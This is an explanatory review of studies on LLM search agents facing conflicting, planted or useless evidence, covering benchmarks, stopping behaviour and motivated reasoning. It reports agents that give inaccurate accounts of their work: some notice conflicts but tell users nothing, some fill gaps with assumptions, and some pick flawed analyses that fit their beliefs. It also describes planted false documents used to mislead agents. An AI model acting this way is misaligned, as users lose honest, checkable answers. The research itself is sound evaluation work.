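In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement on the real web by writing questions that lead to conflicting, outdated or unhelpful search results. For the hardest set, they kept 111 questions that several models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4.1, failed on all 10 to 15 attempts.

They then varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's models. In results from June 2025, o3's accuracy was 11.7% at low effort, 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high. o4-mini's accuracy fell from 6.3% at low effort to 5.4% at medium and 4.5% at high. The team suggested that long reasoning over noisy search results can amplify misleading information.

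These figures are weak evidence that more effort lowers accuracy. On 111 questions, o4-mini fell from seven correct answers to six and then five, which could easily be chance. o3 got 13, 19 and 16 right at the same three settings. Raising the effort setting did not fix the problem, but this setting controls reasoning, so the experiment cannot show what more searches would have done.

Making several separate attempts helped more than reasoning for longer. When o4-mini attempted each question five times at medium effort, at least one attempt was correct on 16.2% of the questions. The model could sometimes reach an answer that it missed on a single attempt, although a user would still have to work out which of the five was right.

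People also found such questions hard. On 50 questions from a larger and slightly easier set, five researchers averaged 38.8% with unrestricted Google access, compared with 28% for o3. When the experimenters gave them five pages per question, one with the correct answer and four with conflicting or misleading information, their average rose to only 50.4%. People therefore do not handle every kind of disagreement between sources as well as they did in *Synthetic Web*, where their scores were near-perfect.

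### Whether the agent saw a conflict

GPT-4o answered the penalty question after opening one article, so it may have had no other figure to compare with 8.7 million and no contradiction to respond to. Its mistake was failing to look for confirmation, rather than ignoring a disagreement it had seen.

The same problem affects the finding that GPT-5.4 always retrieved both true and false evidence. In *DRNOISE*, a record can support the correct answer without contradicting the false one. In one task, the model had to find the code name of an experiment. Both of its searches returned the same five documents: the false summary and four records that explained various labels and keys. None of the records linked the experiment to a particular key, so the false answer was still possible. The model accepted it and stopped, whereas without the summary it had made four searches and found the correct name.

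Conflicts can stay hidden in ordinary web searches too. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) compared three search services on 100 of the harder *SealQA* questions. Brave returned contradictory excerpts for 27% of the questions, Tavily for 21% and Firecrawl for 28%. The question writers had aimed for difficult search results, but the agent usually saw no contradiction in the excerpts, though opening the pages could have revealed more.

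Sometimes an agent does not search at all. When Pham and colleagues asked GPT-5 which two countries share the longest continuous international border, its reasoning summary described the answer as a stable fact that needed no lookup. GPT-5 answered Canada and the United States, but the reference answer is Kazakhstan and Russia, because the border between Canada and the United States is split into two parts.

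The false summary in *DRNOISE* both contradicts the records and gives the agent a complete answer that was previously missing. A correct summary might also shorten the search, so the drop of 2.6 searches combines the agent's response to the conflict with its ordinary tendency to stop once it has an answer.

A control condition with a correct summary would help separate these effects. The experimenters could also pause a run, add a page that contradicts what the agent has already read, and compare the rest of the search with a version in which the added page agrees. Selecting runs in which the agent happened to read both sides would be misleading, because agents that search longer are more likely to find both.

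### When more calls do not mean better checking

An agent can search longer and still give the false answer. In another supplier task from *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 made nine searches with the false summary present, compared with five without it. By the seventh, it had retrieved records showing that Palisade Coatings met every condition. The records also showed that a delivery from Rook Machining, the supplier named in the summary, was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the late delivery again, but the model still answered Rook Machining. Judging the run only by its extra searches would make it look like a success, even though the model failed to act on the evidence it had retrieved.

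Shah and Ozgur describe a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 made 162 calls to build a timeline of regulations and still put the events in the wrong order. In another run, o1 made 10 calls about the price of computing and concluded that the data were incomplete, even though several articles contained the answer.

Forcing an agent to make extra calls does not ensure that it inspects the right source. In one setup in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (September 2026), the harness imposed 1,720 evidence-search calls, which led to only 22 attempts to inspect the target source. The agents' own 3,478 calls led to 381 attempts, a rate more than eight times as high. The comparison is not entirely fair, because agents may choose to make a call when they already have a promising lead.

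Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues reached a similar result in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (November 2026), using an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. They compared one search pass with several methods that let the model search again. On small collections built around the relevant evidence, the more elaborate methods used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain in accuracy. A single pass had already found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

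When the team switched to full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, single-pass accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. None of the methods that searched more recovered the loss. The test covered fact-checking in general and had no matched conflict condition, so it can't be used to determine how the model responds when sources disagree. The result does weaken the assumption that more searching will improve the answer.

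Better measures would record what each extra call was for. An agent might use it to open the original record behind a disputed claim, search for an independent source, or repeat its previous query. Rousseau and colleagues found some useful changes in how models searched. When documents came from sources that looked unreliable, the GPT-5 models more often named a particular source or website in their queries. When documents were irrelevant, GPT-5-nano put exact phrases in quotation marks in about half its queries, up from about 30%.

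### Planted falsehoods and ordinary disagreement

The largest drops in accuracy come from documents written to mislead the agent. In *Synthetic Web*, the false article contains invented evidence and ranks first in the search results. In *DRNOISE*, the false document gives a direct answer, while the correct answer requires combining several records. Both setups are realistic, since people can manipulate search rankings and publish false pages, but they make the wrong answer unusually easy to find and accept.

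Many ordinary disagreements are less one-sided, such as those between a dated old figure and a dated new one. An agent that handles these cases well could still believe a planted summary. An agent trained to distrust summaries could waste searches on harmless differences or reject a correct report.

Agents may answer more accurately when search results conflict than when no result has the correct answer, because conflicting results give them a correct answer to find. On the larger *SealQA* set, o3 scored 34.7% on questions where the search results were expected to mix correct and misleading answers, and 30.0% where they were expected to contain no correct answer. GPT-5 scored 64.6% and 62.7% on the same two groups. The differences are small, and the two groups contain different questions.

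The age of the models also limits these findings. *Synthetic Web* tested models from 2025 and earlier, while the most recent models in *DRNOISE* are from 2026. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published paired test of frontier models released since the autumn. Results can change quickly between generations. On the hardest *SealQA* questions, o3 scored 14.4% at high effort and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, although GPT-5's developers or its search tool may have had access to the published questions.

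## From judging evidence to acting on the judgment

In one supplier task from *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 retrieved the record of Rook Machining's late delivery but still gave that company as its answer. The number of searches can't explain this mistake. The model may not have detected that the record contradicted the summary, or it may have detected the contradiction and answered anyway.

### Where the failure could lie

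Suppose an agent reads two pages that conflict on whether a museum opens on Mondays, then answers even though it has searches left. Three failures could explain this.

The agent may have misjudged the evidence, for instance by missing that the second page contradicts the first. It may have understood the conflict but misjudged what another search would find, assuming that nothing better was available when the museum's own notice was easy to find. Or it may have judged both correctly and answered anyway, because its judgment did not affect its next action.

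Teaching a model to compare pages more carefully would help only if it had misread them, and teaching it to better estimate how useful another search would be would help only if its estimates had been wrong. If the model already gets both right, the harness or the training has to make it act on those judgments.

To find out which failure occurred, researchers have to measure what the agent believes separately from what it does. This is difficult because asking an agent about its evidence mid-run can change what it does next.

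### A search tool that stops working

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (October 2026) avoided this problem by asking its questions in a copy of the conversation. The experiment tested how agents respond to useless results, not conflicting ones, so applying its findings to conflicting evidence is an inference.

The researchers gave agents a search tool and broke it in some conditions. Each question came from HotpotQA and had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed for the answer. An agent could take up to eight actions, including giving the final answer. When the tool was broken, it returned paragraphs from other questions' collections. Across the six conditions, the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three results, or broke at the third result. Giving up early would therefore help in some conditions and hurt in others.

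After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, and the copy answered in one word. The agent never saw the question or the answer. The models whose judgments the team recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Four of them also correctly called a paragraph containing needed facts useful 77 to 98% of the time when they first retrieved it, but Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

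These judgments had little effect on when the agents stopped. With the tool broken throughout, Qwen3-8B judged five results in a row useless on 292 questions and then answered only one of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284, and Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. In nearly all the other runs, the agents kept searching until they ran out of actions.

In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 called every search result irrelevant. At the sixth step it recalled a relevant fact, that a man named Barlow was in a band, but it kept searching until it reached the limit. When the researchers made it answer after five useless results, it got this question right, along with 113 of the other 283 questions.

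The agents might have continued because they expected the tool to recover. To check, the researchers used a separate copy of the conversation to ask each model for its chance of eventually being right if it kept searching and its chance of being right if it answered now. Of the three models tested, Qwen3-8B overestimated its chance if it kept searching, Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chance if it answered now, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated that second chance.

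Models often kept searching even when their own estimates favored answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where it rated answering immediately as more likely to succeed, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. These probabilities are self-reported, so they may not match whatever guides the models' actions. But the results suggest that misjudging the chances of success was not the whole problem.

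### Why success rates are not enough

An agent that always answers at its sixth action will often look as if it responds to evidence. When the tool fails from the start, the agent answers after five useless results, but it would also have answered after five useful ones.

To separate time from evidence, the researchers compared decisions at the same step after different histories:

$$D = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results judged useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest judged useless, an earlier one useful})$$

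$D$ is zero for an agent that decides when to stop only by how long it has searched, because both histories have the same length. $D$ is positive for an agent that stops after a long run of useless results, because an earlier useful result makes the current run shorter. In simulations, an agent that stopped after five useless judgments in a row scored 0.38 rather than 1, because many of the compared decisions came before the fifth result.

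A negative value can be reasonable, since an agent that found something useful earlier has more reason to answer. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of each extra "useless" judgment while controlling for earlier useful results. For the three smallest models, another "useless" judgment lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

### What the prompts changed

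The researchers then tried several additions to the instructions. This table shows $D$ for each, with the enforced rule, described below, for comparison:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | 0.01 |
| Permission and a stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
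| Budget and a price for each call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Permission and a stopping rule in words | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.18 | 0.08 |
| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not tested |
| Stopping rule enforced by the harness | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Allowing the models to answer from memory had little effect on the success of Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, but it made Qwen3-8B answer too soon. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of the questions before seeing any real result.

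The original prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was not obviously a mistake. With the tool broken throughout, adding both facts to the prompt made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answer far more often and Qwen2.5-7B slightly more often, but all three still answered mostly at the deadline. With the limit raised to 16, the typical answer came at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. Qwen3-8B's tool calls rose from 5.8 to 12.0 per question, while its success rate fell from 20.3% to 18.3%.

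Telling the models to answer from their own knowledge after five useless results in a row worked only partly for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, and not at all for the other two. Showing the models how many useless results they had seen in a row and asking them to weigh continuing against answering also did not make them stop based on that count.

Claude Haiku 4.5's results show that an agent's success rate is a poor guide to why it stops searching. When the prompt set a penalty of 0.05 points per call, the model's success rate over the six conditions rose from 51.8% to 66.3%, higher than the 61.1% it reached with the enforced rule. Yet at the same step, it was about as likely to answer after a long failure as after a short one. Part of the gain came from a fix for badly formatted actions, which the earlier runs lacked.

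In *DRNOISE*, by contrast, advice to check summaries against individual records greatly reduced GPT-5.4's errors. That advice specified which check to make, while the prompts here were mainly about when to stop. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of instruction works better.

### Letting the harness make the decision

Under the enforced rule, once the agent has judged five results in a row useless, the harness removes the search actions, so the agent can only answer. The agent still judges the evidence, but it no longer has to stop searching on its own.

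The table gives success rates averaged over the six conditions. Search-R1 is the agent trained with reinforcement learning that Jin and colleagues introduced.

| Agent | Original prompt | Stated budget | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% |
| Search-R1 | 40.3% | not tested | 42.7% |
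| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | not tested | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | not tested | 65.3% |

Positive values of $D$ are unsurprising under the rule because the harness makes the agent stop based on its judgments. The gain in success is more informative, and it was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose success rate rose from 0% to 38% when the tool never worked. Under the rule, the agents stopped at nearly the same point when their budget was doubled.

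A stated budget did about as well as the enforced rule for three of the four models tested with both, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B, whose main fault was answering too early. The enforced rule can only end a search, so it can't prevent a premature answer. Qwen2.5-7B got its best result, 37.5%, when the rule was combined with a stated budget.

Some of the rule's benefit came from making agents answer before their actions ran out. When the researchers replaced the agent's judgments with random ones, keeping the share of "useless" judgments the same, success fell by only 1.1 to 2.9 points for the three smallest models. A program that counted the words shared by the question and the result did about as well as the models' own judgments. This is plausible here because unrelated paragraphs are easy to spot, but word counts would be a poor way to detect disagreement between two pages that use the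 same terms.

The threshold of five also suits this experiment especially well, because the tool recovered after at most three failures or not at all. When the researchers made it recover after five failures, the rule stopped the agent just before the results became useful. Qwen3-8B's success rate was 19.7% with the rule, compared with 41.0% without it.

Asking for a judgment after every result adds three to five model calls per question. The harness can often avoid these calls by reading the judgment from the agent's visible reasoning. A simple keyword reader kept success within about one point of the enforced rule for Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models. It did not work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote down a judgment.

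### Larger and specially trained agents

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had been broken from the start than if it had broken at the third result. When the tool was broken throughout, the agent answered 69 of 100 questions on its own.

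Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 often continued for too long. The enforced rule took effect on 65 of those 100 questions. Without the rule, the model used up its budget on 29 of the same 65. The rule raised its success rate with a broken tool from 40% to 51%, but the gain over all six conditions was small enough to be due to chance.

Extended reasoning made agents stop earlier but did not make them more responsive to the evidence. When the tool was broken throughout, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions with reasoning on, compared with 11% with it off. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered 47% of the questions before seeing a real result.

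Training an agent to search did not solve the problem either. With a broken tool, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of the questions and kept searching until its budget ran out on 45%. At the same step, it was no more likely to answer when the tool had been failing for longer.

Other large models can also do worse with a search tool that finds nothing useful than with no tool. For a test on the LiveBrowseComp benchmark, researchers removed every document that supported an answer from the search index. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, MiniMax M2.5's accuracy fell from 44.5% without tools to 8.0% with this index, and Kimi-K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. These figures don't show whether the models ran out of searches, declined to answer or changed their minds.

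### What might carry over to conflicts

The usual mistake with a broken tool is to search for too long, but when sources conflict, the greater danger is often stopping too soon. A harness that forces an answer could therefore make a conflict harder to resolve correctly. The equivalent safeguard for conflicts would be to prevent the agent from answering until it has made a suitable check.

The gap between judgment and action might carry over to conflicting evidence. If a model can label a result correctly and then act as if it had not, it may also detect a conflict correctly without checking further. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* cites a study with a similar finding, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which agents carried wrong tool output into their answers even when they had noted the conflict in their reasoning.

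The gap may also depend on which actions are available. In one version of the broken-tool experiment, the agents had a slower backup search that always worked, and the prompt suggested using it when the main search was not useful. Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B did so on only 17%. Some models can evidently act on a poor result when the next step is obvious. When evidence conflicts, the next step is often unclear because the agent has to work out which source could settle the conflict.

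### Noticing, following up and telling the user

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts directly and tested five combinations of model and harness: Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5 in OpenHands, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B in Qwen-Agent, and Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B in its own harness. GPT-5 also judged the run records on three measures.

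*Identify* measures whether the agent recognized a problem before its final message. The judge looked for a specific disagreement, a statement that the agent's earlier belief was wrong, or a named fact that the agent could not find. The score combines the share of conflict tasks that the agent flagged with the share of its flags that were on conflict tasks, and a perfect score is 100%.

*Solve* is the share of runs with a flagged problem in which the agent then made at least one more tool call, finished with an answer, and never repeated an identical call during the run. The new call does not have to address the conflict. An agent that notices a disagreement about opening days and then looks up ticket prices would pass. Checking the museum's notice would not be enough if the agent had repeated any call earlier or later in the run.

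*Escalate* measures what this reference calls reporting uncertainty. It is the share of wrong answers on conflict tasks in which the final message told the user about a specific disagreement or alternative. A general remark such as "please verify this" does not count.

Both sets of conflict tasks had controls, but the controls were more closely matched in the first. In that controlled setting, the agent received a question with two contradictory passages, and the control was the same question with two passages that agreed. The second setting used hard search tasks on which the model confidently gave a wrong answer from memory. Its controls were different questions, so they may also have differed in difficulty.

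In the controlled setting, the share of wrong answers that reported the disagreement ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 68% for Nemotron. *Identify* and *Solve* were close to zero, which means little because an agent that answers immediately has no earlier message to judge. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 58% with consistent passages to 3% with contradictory ones. If one of the passages is right, choosing at random should score above 3%, so a correct answer probably required more than picking the right passage.

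The clearest gap between noticing a conflict and reporting it came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. It scored 90% on *Identify* but followed up in 38% of the runs with a flagged problem. It answered 55% of the 116 conflict questions correctly and reported a specific conflict in none of its roughly 50 wrong answers.

Across agents and test sets, higher accuracy was associated with lower rates of following up on conflicts and reporting them. But this pattern comes from comparing different models, harnesses and tasks, so it does not show that making an agent more accurate would make it less likely to report conflicts.

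Sun and colleagues also found that conflicts tended to surface early. They recorded the first mention of the correct answer in runs that ended wrongly, and of the model's remembered answer in runs that ended correctly. Both kinds of mention peaked in the first tenth of the run. Agents therefore often had time to follow up, but mentioning an answer doesn't establish that the agent recognized a conflict. A model might state its remembered answer in its first sentence, before retrieving anything that contradicts it.

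The conflict labels have a similar weakness. On the search tasks, they mark cases where the model's memory disagreed with the reference answer, whether or not the agent found a page with the correct answer. An agent that never retrieved such a page had no contradiction to notice. Low scores for GPT-5 can also result from the judge not seeing its full reasoning, which OpenAI does not release.

On a deliberately difficult sample, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 70% of the *Identify* labels and 72% of the *Escalate* labels. The annotators agreed with each other 76% and 85% of the time, respectively.

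### Asking for more openness

Sun and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions to ask the agents to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, name any conflict, and mention remaining uncertainty in the final answer. The agents still had to give an answer.

The effect on reporting was large on MoNaCo, a set of questions that require facts from many documents:

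| Model | Wrong answers that reported a conflict | With the added instructions | Accuracy on conflict questions | With the added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |

Across the 15 combinations of five agents and three sets of search tasks, accuracy fell in 9, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 1. Some combinations had very few conflict questions (Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only 11 on one set), and the researchers did not test whether the changes were larger than chance alone would produce.

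The instructions did not work everywhere. On BrowseComp, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a conflict in only 3.9% of its wrong answers even with the added paragraph, and its *Identify* score fell from 90% to 62.5%. Better reporting is also different from escalated verification, because an agent may tell the user that an answer is doubtful without trying any further to settle the doubt.

### Answering before the evidence is good enough

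An agent can also stop before it has much evidence to judge. SeekBench, a benchmark Shao and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, compares an agent's decision to answer with an outside rating of its evidence. As described earlier, reinforcement learning reduced the share of runs that answered without ever reaching good evidence. Adding examples to the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, without reinforcement learning, also lowered the share, from 63.1% to 51.1%.

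Training also raised the share of runs that reached good evidence but never gave an answer, from 3.0% to 8.5%. When the trained agents did answer, they were right 31.6% of the time with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without it, so most of their answers were wrong even when they had good evidence.

The size of the training effect is uncertain. The 2025 version of the study reports a premature-answer rate of 35.3% for the trained agents, but *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites SeekBench for a rate of 76.5%. The figures may come from different versions or definitions.

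SeekBench also cannot show which of the three failures caused a premature answer, because Shao and colleagues did not ask the agents how good they thought the evidence was. An agent that answered on poor evidence may have thought it was good, or known it was poor and answered anyway.

Premature stopping persists in much stronger models. *DOGBENCH* tested seven agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on updating software documentation. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent found related material but stopped before reading the decisive code, test or specification, and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 27.5%, it inspected relevant evidence but left needed information out of the final text. A submission can fall into both categories.

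The number of tool actions an agent took was almost unrelated to the task's difficulty (correlation 0.03). An agent that stopped investigating early could still take many more steps to draft and revise its text, so its run was not necessarily short.

### Possible explanations

The agent might lose track of a conflict as its history grows. This is plausible for the runs in *Accurate but Not Humble*, which could last 50 rounds. But it does not explain the broken-tool results, where runs had at most eight actions and most models ignored even a count shown to them directly. The MoNaCo results with added instructions also suggest that models can often still name a disagreement at the end of a long run, though the instructions may have helped partly by making the agents write conflicts down along the way, which would keep them from losing track.

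Training could instead have taught agents habits that they follow regardless of their judgments. A reward for the final answer gives no extra credit for stopping at the right time or giving an honest warning. Liu and colleagues suggest that such coarse rewards may contribute to premature stopping. Search-R1's behavior fits this explanation, but general-purpose models without its search training also failed to use their judgments to decide when to stop. None of these studies changed only the reward, so they cannot establish the cause. The required answer format may also matter, since a benchmark that asks for a single name or number leaves little room for a warning.

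Agents might also have good reasons to doubt that another search would help. For example, after two travel blogs disagree, a third can be less useful than the first. Such doubt could justify some of the low *Solve* scores, but it cannot explain why agents kept using a broken search tool, since doubt would have led them to stop.

Excessive optimism could explain the extra searches. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks they completed only 22% of the time. An agent that expects its next search to succeed will continue for too long, although overconfidence in its current answer would make it stop too early.

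Even when an agent is right that more searching wouldn't help, it still has a reason to tell the user about the conflict. Doubting that more searching would help therefore cannot explain the roughly 50 wrong answers in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported no specific conflict.

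## Searching harder against unwelcome evidence

An agent that follows up on only some of its results might keep checking when a page contradicts its current answer and stop when a page supports it. People often behave this way. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found that readers argued against political arguments they disagreed with and accepted the others uncritically. Chen and Heese (2026), in *Fishing for Good News*, found that people who could gain from a selfish choice were more likely to keep looking for information after learning that the choice would harm others, and more likely to stop after learning that it was harmless. Chen and Heese found no evidence that this left others worse off, so searching unevenly does not necessarily do harm.

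### The case for checking surprises

Suppose two independent sources, each right 80% of the time, list the museum as open on Mondays. If a third agrees, its report has about a 1.5% chance of being wrong, but if it lists the museum as closed, that chance is 80%. An agent that can check only some reports for errors should start with the surprising one.

Wald's test also leads to unequal effort, because a contradiction reduces the lead and prolongs the search. But the test does not favor "open", since an equal lead for "closed" would also end the search.

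The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), defended a similar habit in people, using a dispute over whether capital punishment deters murder. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) describes his view as that it is practically rational to analyze contrary evidence more closely than supporting evidence, which differs from dismissing it by reflex. Someone who looks for flaws only in unwelcome studies will find flaws only in those, and will end up too confident unless they allow for the flaws they did not look for in the others.

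### Stopping at the first welcome result

Now suppose a claim is false and each independent source wrongly supports it 30% of the time. An agent that leans toward the claim stops at the first source that supports it, with up to three searches allowed. The search ends without support only if all three sources deny the claim, so the chance that it ends on support is

$$1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657$$

With ten searches allowed, the chance would be 97%.

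Whether this misleads the agent depends on what it does with the earlier denials. Suppose that sources support true claims 70% of the time and that the agent starts with a belief of 0.5:

| Results in order | Chance if the claim is false | Belief from the last source alone | Belief from all the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Denial, support | 21% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Denial, denial, support | 14.7% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
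| Three denials | 34.3% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

An agent that trusts the last source accepts the false claim 65.7% of the time. An agent that weighs all the results favors the claim only when the first source supports it, which happens 30% of the time. For the second agent, the one-sided search adds no risk beyond that of reading a single source.

The search is still a poor plan. After an initial denial, the agent stops at the first support, so the supporting results can at best tie with the denials and never justify switching answers. If true and false claims are equally common, the agent makes 1.8 searches on average and is right 70% of the time, the same accuracy as stopping after one search. Searching until two sources agree would take 2.4 searches on average and raise accuracy to 78%.

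A designer can test for this kind of bias by comparing the agent's average belief after searching with its belief before. The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, people cannot rationally predict which way an inquiry will shift their opinion. In the example, beliefs based on all the results average 0.5, the same as before the search. Beliefs based on only the last source average 0.63, so the agent could predict that searching would make it more confident in the claim. Dorst rejects the standard assumptions for evidence that is hard to interpret, but the reports in this example are unambiguous.

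### The dispute over optional stopping

Statisticians call it optional stopping when a researcher looks at the results while deciding whether to collect more data. They disagree about whether this changes what the results show.

Samuel Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, illustrates the dispute with two researchers who test whether white-eyed and red-eyed fruit flies are equally common. The first planned to catch 12 flies, and the second planned to stop at the third red-eyed fly. Both catch nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones. If the two types were equally common, the chance of catching at least nine white-eyed flies would be about 7% under the first plan and 3% under the second. At the usual 5% threshold, the same result is therefore statistically significant only for the second researcher.

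The stopping rule principle holds that the same data provide the same evidence however the researcher decided to stop. Bayesians can accept it because their beliefs depend on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. For two denials followed by a support, the ratio of these probabilities is

$$\frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{false})} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} = \frac{3}{7}$$

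The stopping rule would multiply the top and bottom of the ratio by the same factor, which cancels. The factor cancels only if the decision to stop carries no information beyond the results. It would not cancel if someone who knew the answer told the agent when to stop.

In a discussion published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the statistician Peter Armitage objected to the principle. He said that if an investigator deliberately stops once the data have departed far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Leonard Savage replied that a Bayesian is hard to mislead in this way. He imagined someone drawing balls with replacement from an urn with three black balls and one red one, hoping to show that it has three red and one black. Even with unlimited draws, that person has only a 1 in 27 chance of ever reaching odds of 10 to 1 for the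 false hypothesis.

Odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the false claim would require three more sources that support it than contradict it. An agent with unlimited searches would reach that lead only about 8% of the time, but it would be certain to find a single supporting source eventually.

Error-rate statisticians judge evidence by how often the method that produced it would go wrong. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) argues that data support a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. A search that stops as soon as it finds support fails this requirement, because a false claim passes 65.7% of the time. Mayo also argues that Bayesians are less safe than Savage's urn example suggests. If the hypothesis specifies an exact average and the prior is spread evenly over all values, an investigator who samples for long enough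 is certain to make the hypothesis look improbable even if it is true. Savage answered that such a prior already treats values close to the hypothesized one as very unlikely. Either way, the Bayesian defense depends on suitable starting assumptions, as *Safe Testing* (2019) also notes.

For a search agent, the defense also depends on the agent remembering its earlier results. Suppose the harness has cut those results from the agent's context, leaving only the final supporting one. The agent now knows only that its search ended on support, which happens 97.3% of the time for a true claim and 65.7% of the time for a false one. Its belief should therefore be about 0.60 instead of 0.70. Even a Bayesian agent has to take the stopping rule into account to work this out, because it no longer has the whole record.

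Discounting earlier results can do as much harm as losing them. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) describes a model of belief in which older evidence can count for less than newer evidence, as much, or more. Suppose each result counts half as much as the next one. A final supporting result then outweighs any number of earlier denials, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never reaches 1 after finitely many terms. The agent would favor the false claim in every search that ends on support, which is 65.7% of searches, even though it remembers every denial. Mayo's description fits this agent better than Savage's.

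*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that some models, including both modes of Qwen3 tested, changed their beliefs more when the same evidence came first than when it came later. Searching may make order matter more. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), the order of the initial evidence appeared to affect final answers more when agents searched for documents and opened them than when they received all the evidence at the outset. Listing all the results again before the agent answers might therefore reduce the effect of order.

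### Separating unequal search from unequal updating

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Eddie Yang (2026) looked for both kinds of bias in agents that analyze data. The agents had no web access, so "search" here means running further analyses.

In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 synthetic patient records and had to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer. Yang labeled the exposure as alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others, without changing the numbers. All four agents had earlier rated alcohol as the more likely cause.

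Yang built two versions of the data. In one, the exposure is harmful, but adjusting for medical visits and medications recorded after the exposure makes the harm appear smaller. In the other, the exposure is harmless, but the same flawed adjustment makes it look harmful. Unequal search means an agent does more work after the correct analysis gives an unexpected result. Unequal updating means it uses the data differently depending on whether the result fits its beliefs, for example by preferring the flawed analysis when it gives the expected answer.

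The table shows the average number of commands each agent ran after it first carried out the correct analysis:

| Agent | Harm found, alcohol (expected) | Harm found, vaccine (unexpected) | No harm found, vaccine (expected) | No harm found, alcohol (unexpected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.08 | 4.48 | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.96 | 19.24 | 14.24 | 17.56 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.92 | 4.18 | 3.22 | 3.67 |
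| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.98 | 5.18 | 5.14 | 4.80 |

Three agents did more work after the unexpected result in both versions, although some of the differences are small. The extra work alone could be sensible checking, but the choice of final analysis is more worrying. When the exposure was harmful, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the flawed adjustment in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs, and GLM-5.2 did so in 72% of the vaccine runs and 40% of the alcohol runs. When the exposure was harmless, GLM-5.2 preferred it in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

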